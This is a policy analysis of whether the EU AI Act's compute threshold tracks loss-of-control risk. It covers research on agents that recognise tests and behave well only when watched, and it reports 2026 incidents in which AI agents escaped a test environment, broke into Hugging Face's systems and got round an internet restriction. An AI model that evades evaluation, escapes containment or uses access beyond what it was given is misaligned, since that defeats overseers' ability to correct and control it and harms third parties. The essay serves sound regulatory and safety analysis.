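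Cohen's rule also differs from the Act's presumption because it would apply only to systems that combine high compute with planning towards long-term goals. It would exempt systems that purely imitate people, whatever their size. In its recommendations for the AI summit in South Korea, CFG, a European think tank, asked governments to ban long-term planning agents until somebody proved them safe, and separately to treat models trained with 10^25 FLOP or more as high-risk.

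A year later, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" as an alternative to agents. It would explain what it observes and estimate how likely an answer is to be true, without pursuing goals of its own. Its training would have a single best solution, the correct probabilities, and more compute would bring the system closer to it. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect a Scientist AI to become safer with more compute.

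"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" argues that more compute would make AI agents more dangerous but would make Scientist AI, the non-agentic system it proposes, safer. More dangerous plans take more compute, so extra compute makes an agent more likely to escape human control, and it also adds abilities that would make an escape more harmful. If both claims are right, a total of 10^27 FLOP would be a reason to worry about an agent and a reason to trust a Scientist AI. The claim about Scientist AI is less certain, since the system is a research plan and its firm guarantees hold only as compute grows without limit.

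Researchers disagree about how likely loss of control is. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) calls the likelihood of extreme control failures "highly contentious" and the scenarios hypothetical because AI systems of the time lacked the necessary abilities. The full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) adds that losing control of a system wouldn't have to end in catastrophe, just as computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, suggested in October 2026 that some of the industry's warnings about human extinction could be marketing, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. She saw the current risks mainly in cybersecurity.

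### Where the EU rules name the danger

Recital 110 of the Act lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks that need attention, and also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. Under the same recital, systemic risk increases with a model's capabilities and reach, and depends on its autonomy and access to tools.

Annex XIII lets the Commission consider a model's autonomy and tools when deciding whether to designate it as having systemic risk, but neither affects the presumption in Article 51(2). The legislators therefore saw the danger more broadly than the compute threshold suggests, and left the factors they couldn't quantify to the Commission's judgment.

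The safety chapter of the code of practice, which Bengio helped draft, makes loss of control one of four risks that signatories must always assess. The other three are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The chapter defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Providers are also to look separately at a model's capabilities, its "propensities" (what it tends to do) and its "affordances" (what its circumstances allow it to do).

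### Capability, propensity and access

The division into capability, propensity and access is useful for judging the compute threshold. *Capability* covers abilities such as finding flaws in software, planning over several days, or deceiving a supervisor. *Propensity* is what a system tends to pursue when it has a choice. *Access* includes its tools, network connections and permission to act without approval. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues divide agency in nearly the same way. Their example of a mind without access is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but can't act on the world.

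A system escapes control only if all three are present, which a simple product can express:

P(loss of control) = P(able) × P(tries, if able) × P(has an opening, if it tries)

If any factor is close to zero, so is the result. Nobody can yet estimate these factors reliably, but the formula helps show where a count of operations fits in.

Compute is evidence about the first factor because more training generally makes a model better at the things an escape would require, though efficient models like DeepSeek's have shown exceptions.

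The link between compute and propensity, or what a system tends to pursue, is much weaker. Propensity depends on what the developer rewarded, and two developers can use the same amount of compute to train systems on quite different rewards. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues do cite experimental evidence that current AI systems become more prone to misaligned and deceptive behaviour as developers train them with more compute. One plausible reason is that a stronger system finds more ways to satisfy a badly specified goal without doing what the developer intended. But the effect may come from the type of training that developers add when they have more compute, which the total amount of compute doesn't show.

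People mostly decide after training which systems a model can access. A bank can connect a model to its payment system or limit it to a chat window without changing the amount of compute used to train it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, a December 2025 paper that applies methods from safety engineering, describes one route to catastrophe in which people deliberately put a highly capable model in charge of a critical system and then lose control of that system. Its case studies come from accidents in which AI was one component of a larger control system. In such a system, the damage depends heavily on what the AI component is connected to.

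Osogami (2025) argues in *Position* that training compute is a poor measure for agents that get much of their ability from inference. He proposes basing regulation on autonomy, measured by how long a sequence of actions an agent can carry out by itself. An agent that needs approval after every step would face lighter rules than one that acts for days unattended. This measure is more closely related to loss of control than compute is, but a regulator can observe it only once the agent exists, and a customer can change it by altering a setting.

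The three factors also affect each other. A system that is good at hacking can gain access it was not given, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they exploited an unknown software flaw to reach the internet. A system that is good at deception can hide what it tends to do. Compute is therefore also somewhat informative about propensity and access, but the relationship is too indirect for anyone to estimate.

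### Two systems with the same compute

In a hypothetical example, two developers each train a model with 10^26 FLOP. The first trains a predictor that estimates the probability of various answers and runs on a computer with no outside connection. The second spends much of its compute on reinforcement learning so that its model learns to finish long tasks, then gives the model a browser and permission to run programs. A third developer trains a smaller agent in the same way with 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The percentages in the table are invented.

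| System | Training compute | Able | Tries, if able | Has an opening | Chance of losing control | Presumption applies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor, no goals or tools | 10^26 | 50% | 0.1% | 10% | 0.005% | Yes |
| Agent with internet access | 10^26 | 50% | 5% | 50% | 1.25% | Yes |
| Smaller agent with internet access | 9 × 10^24 | 20% | 5% | 50% | 0.5% | No |

The large agent is 250 times as dangerous as the predictor, although both were trained with the same compute. The small agent was trained with less than a tenth of that compute but is 100 times as dangerous as the predictor, and it is the only one of the three that the presumption doesn't cover. The size of these differences depends on the numbers chosen. But whenever propensity and access vary more between systems than capability does, ranking the systems by compute will put many of them in the wrong order.

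The low percentages in the predictor's row describe how its developer uses it today, so they don't justify exempting it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues point out that a user can turn a predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer, and feeding back what happened. GPT-4 was not an autonomous system when OpenAI released it, but people quickly connected it to the web, other software and chemistry equipment.

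Cohen's exemption for systems that imitate people has the same difficulty. He argues that a better imitator behaves more like a human, so its actions stay within what humans can do, whatever calculations it performs internally. But he conceded in the interview that someone might be able to retrain such a system towards another objective and unlock abilities it had not been using. The paper on Scientist AI, which he co-wrote, gives a stronger warning that a system that only imitates people could outperform them by running many copies of itself and exchanging information between them quickly, and that ordinary human flaws or instincts for self-preservation could then be dangerous. If that is right, an imitator's size matters, and there is reason for the Act not to exempt it.

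### Why compute may still be the best early sign

To classify models by propensity instead, the Commission would have to find out whether a system would escape if it could. The most direct test is to give it the chance, but a sufficiently capable system might actually escape during the test. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Cohen was a fellow, presents this as the central difficulty of testing such agents.

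A tester can fake the opportunity, so that the agent thinks it is acting in the real world. Cohen expects this to work until an agent sees through it, after which the agent would behave well for as long as it believed it was being tested. He said that even hundreds of papers showing that the method worked on the best agents of their day would have no bearing on the first agent that could recognise a test. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues argue more generally that tests can sometimes show that a model has dangerous abilities but can't reliably show that it lacks them, so decisions based on such tests need a large margin of safety.

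Counting operations avoids this problem because a model can't change how many operations its training took by behaving differently when examined. The count also relates to capability, the factor that takes longest to change. Building a highly capable model takes months and a lot of money, while a developer can alter its goals with relatively little further training, and a customer can give it internet access in minutes. Officials who examined only systems that already had bad goals and broad access would often reach a model after it had spread.

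A system with bad goals but little ability is usually easy to stop, so the scientists concentrate on the most capable systems. The computer worms they mention are a partial exception, because people have never got rid of them even though worms have almost no intelligence. But a worm does only what its author wrote, and defenders can learn to recognise it. The severe outcomes in these papers require a system that adapts when people try to stop it.

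Knowing a model's total training compute early is more valuable for loss of control than for most other risks. An agent already takes actions during reinforcement learning, so it can act against its developer's instructions before training ends, whereas a model can help a terrorist only after somebody gives them access to it.

All this supports using compute to decide which models to examine, as defenders of the filter propose, but it doesn't support 10^25 FLOP in particular. By Cohen's reasoning, the right threshold is the largest amount of compute at which experts are still confident that no system could escape control. Nobody has shown that experts stop being confident at 10^25 FLOP, and the right threshold would fall as methods improve.

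### What happened in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for signs of deception, reported the most direct evidence on whether models recognise tests. Over one OpenAI training run, the share of cases in which the model showed that it recognised a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The model had begun to acquire the ability that Cohen had warned about in a hypothetical future agent.

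The result is weak evidence that compute predicts this behaviour. Compute increased over that run, as it does over any run, but recognition rose tenfold while the cumulative total may have grown very little. A regulator who looked only at the total might have seen a rise of 10%, for example. Recognising a test is also not a bad goal in itself; its main effect is to make other results, including good ones, harder to trust.

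In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported how often two OpenAI models took a serious, unrequested action in simulated tests. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with some safeguards switched off, did so in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web.

The newer model did it more than four times as often, but the figures combine propensity with capability. A run counts only if the model carries the action through, so the rate is the share of runs in which the model tries, multiplied by the share of attempts that succeed. If both models tried in 30% of runs, and Astra succeeded in 97% of its attempts and Sol in 21%, the results would be almost the same as those reported, and Astra would be more capable but no more inclined to misbehave. If both succeeded whenever they tried, the whole difference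 would be in propensity. A company would respond differently in the two cases, since retraining a model's goals does little to reduce its skill.

Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that agents running on two OpenAI models, including Sol, escaped a secure test environment that July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that some of its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in an OpenAI training run got round a restriction on its internet connection, and the company stopped the run.

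Whether these were losses of control depends on the definition. The agents acted outside human direction, but OpenAI was able to contain them once it knew what they were doing. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The incidents were real, though far milder than the hypothetical scenarios in the scientists' papers.

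They also show how hard it is to tell what an agent was trying to do, even afterwards. Stan's report in July described the attack as an attempt to cheat on an evaluation. A month later METR, an independent evaluator, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation scored them, and were less interested in stealing the answers. If investigators need weeks to work out an agent's aims after it has acted, a regulator is unlikely to know them reliably in advance.

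### Why the evidence doesn't show a link to compute

These results are not enough to conclude that bigger models misbehave more. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of Sol or Astra, so nobody outside the company can say how much their compute differs or be certain that Astra took more. Even if the figures were public, two data points would be too few to establish a trend. The two models also differ in their training methods and safeguards.

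The published results include no models well below 10^25 FLOP run through the same simulations, which is the comparison that matters most for the EU threshold. Compute would be a poor filter for this danger if a small model with the same tools did the same thing in 10% of runs, but would look much better if small models never managed it. The results reported so far are consistent with both possibilities.

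The known incidents are also biased toward the companies that train the largest models, because those companies run the most agents, carry out the most demanding tests and attract the most outside investigators. A small firm might never notice that its agent had got onto someone else's server. Even if every agent were equally likely to escape control, most known cases would come from the companies with the largest models.

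A proper study would compare several models that one developer trained with different amounts of compute but gave the same later training and tools. It would count attempted misbehaviour separately from successful misbehaviour. The developer could then keep model size fixed and vary the amount of reinforcement learning. If misbehaviour rose with reinforcement learning but hardly with size, the Commission would have reason to look at how a company divides its compute. Large developers probably have much of the necessary data from their own experiments.

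### What the panel and the AI Office asked

Until August 2026 the Commission depended on what companies chose to share. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May that the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model but had not yet discussed access, while the British institute had already tested the model. According to Agence Europe, Virkkunen said that from August companies would have to answer requests for information and, where necessary, give access to their models.

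The Commission again relied on what the companies volunteered about the July incidents. Officials said both had briefed them before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office sent its first binding requests on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set covered the safety and security of models, outside evaluations, and how companies monitor models once on the market. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the models itself.

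Virkkunen called the special meeting of the panel on 9 October. Its members discussed the incidents, "monitorability" (how well people can follow what a model is doing) and recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build better AI systems). The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to list every case in which a model had breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had since changed in their risk assessment and security. The AI Office had found that the documents they volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report.

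The questions the Commission has described concern access and behaviour, not the size of training runs. On 23 November the panel met in person for the first time and discussed the scope of its initial work on loss of control, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and evaluations. It hasn't announced any findings. The two companies' answers could be more informative than anything published so far, since a full list of breaches would include minor ones and near misses that never reached the press. If the panel also asked for the training compute of each model involved, it could begin the missing comparison between compute and breaches.

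### Does the Act apply before release?

The companies may dispute whether they had to answer for these incidents. Some legal experts hold that the Act applies only to models already on the market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. They can cite Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

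Under that position, the rules would take hold when containment had already failed, although assessing loss of control is meant to prevent that failure. The position also fits poorly with the Commission's guidelines, which can require a provider to notify before training begins. Farrell takes the broader view in an analysis summarised by the EU AI Act Newsletter, arguing that the Act addresses systemic risks from cyber capabilities along the whole lifecycle, including pre-training, and that this gives the AI Office a basis for some oversight of a model if its developer plans to release it in the EU.

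The two readings differ much more for a model that a company keeps for its own use than for one it intends to sell in Europe, because a seller will eventually have to show that it assessed and reduced the risks. A developer could train a very capable agent with 10^27 FLOP, use it only for internal research in another country, and plausibly argue that it had placed nothing on the EU market. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues had already criticised governance plans that leave out systems still in research and development. The exclusion may not help OpenAI much. Sol was its flagship model by July, and if it was on sale in the EU when the agents escaped, the test didn't take place before its release.

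One of the better arguments for compute is that the total is known during training, but that is an advantage only if the regulator can act on it then. The argument is weaker because the Commission has so far claimed less power over that period than it would need.

### Scrutiny without a ranking

Sol, Astra and Anthropic's recent models are almost certainly above 10^25 FLOP, since outside estimates put several of the same companies' 2024 and 2025 models well above it. The presumption therefore places them in the stricter tier without proof that they are inclined to escape. The duties in Article 55 apply only to that tier. If the tier had depended on evidence of a dangerous propensity, the companies could have spent the summer arguing about whether the evidence was good enough.

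A higher threshold would probably have had the same result. These models are among the most capable, so they would qualify at 10^26 if developers have continued to scale up, and the Commission could designate any that fell below that threshold. The events of 2026 are a reason to keep a trigger that doesn't require proof of intent, but they don't show that it has to cover the dozens of weaker models above 10^25.

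The main drawback of covering those weaker models is that they take up staff attention. Soares reported that the AI Office's safety team had 38 people in July. If it concentrates on about ten companies, it has roughly four people for each, which is below the lowest ratio that the chairs of the code's safety chapter had in mind. A specialist can need weeks to understand why an agent broke out of a test, and time spent on a translation model just over the threshold leaves less for that work.

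The presumption doesn't help the AI Office decide which of the ten companies to examine first. The company with the largest training run may keep its agents in well-secured test environments, while a smaller rival gives its agents broad access to the internet. Providers already have two pieces of information that would be more useful than a more exact compute total: how much of the training compute went into reinforcement learning on long tasks, and what the model could access during that training. The Commission already asks providers in its guidelines to explain how they estimated their compute, so breaking the estimate down by type of training would add little work. Asking what the model could access would be new, but similar to the questions that the panel has just helped put to OpenAI and Anthropic.

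Agents built on models below the threshold remain the larger gap. If someone downloads a model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, gives it tools and leaves it running for weeks, nobody has to notify the Commission. Such an agent is probably much less able to resist being shut down than Astra would be, but this is an inference from its capabilities, because nobody has published a comparison. Running the same simulations on a few widely used open models would take little compute compared with training them, and would show whether the gap matters yet.
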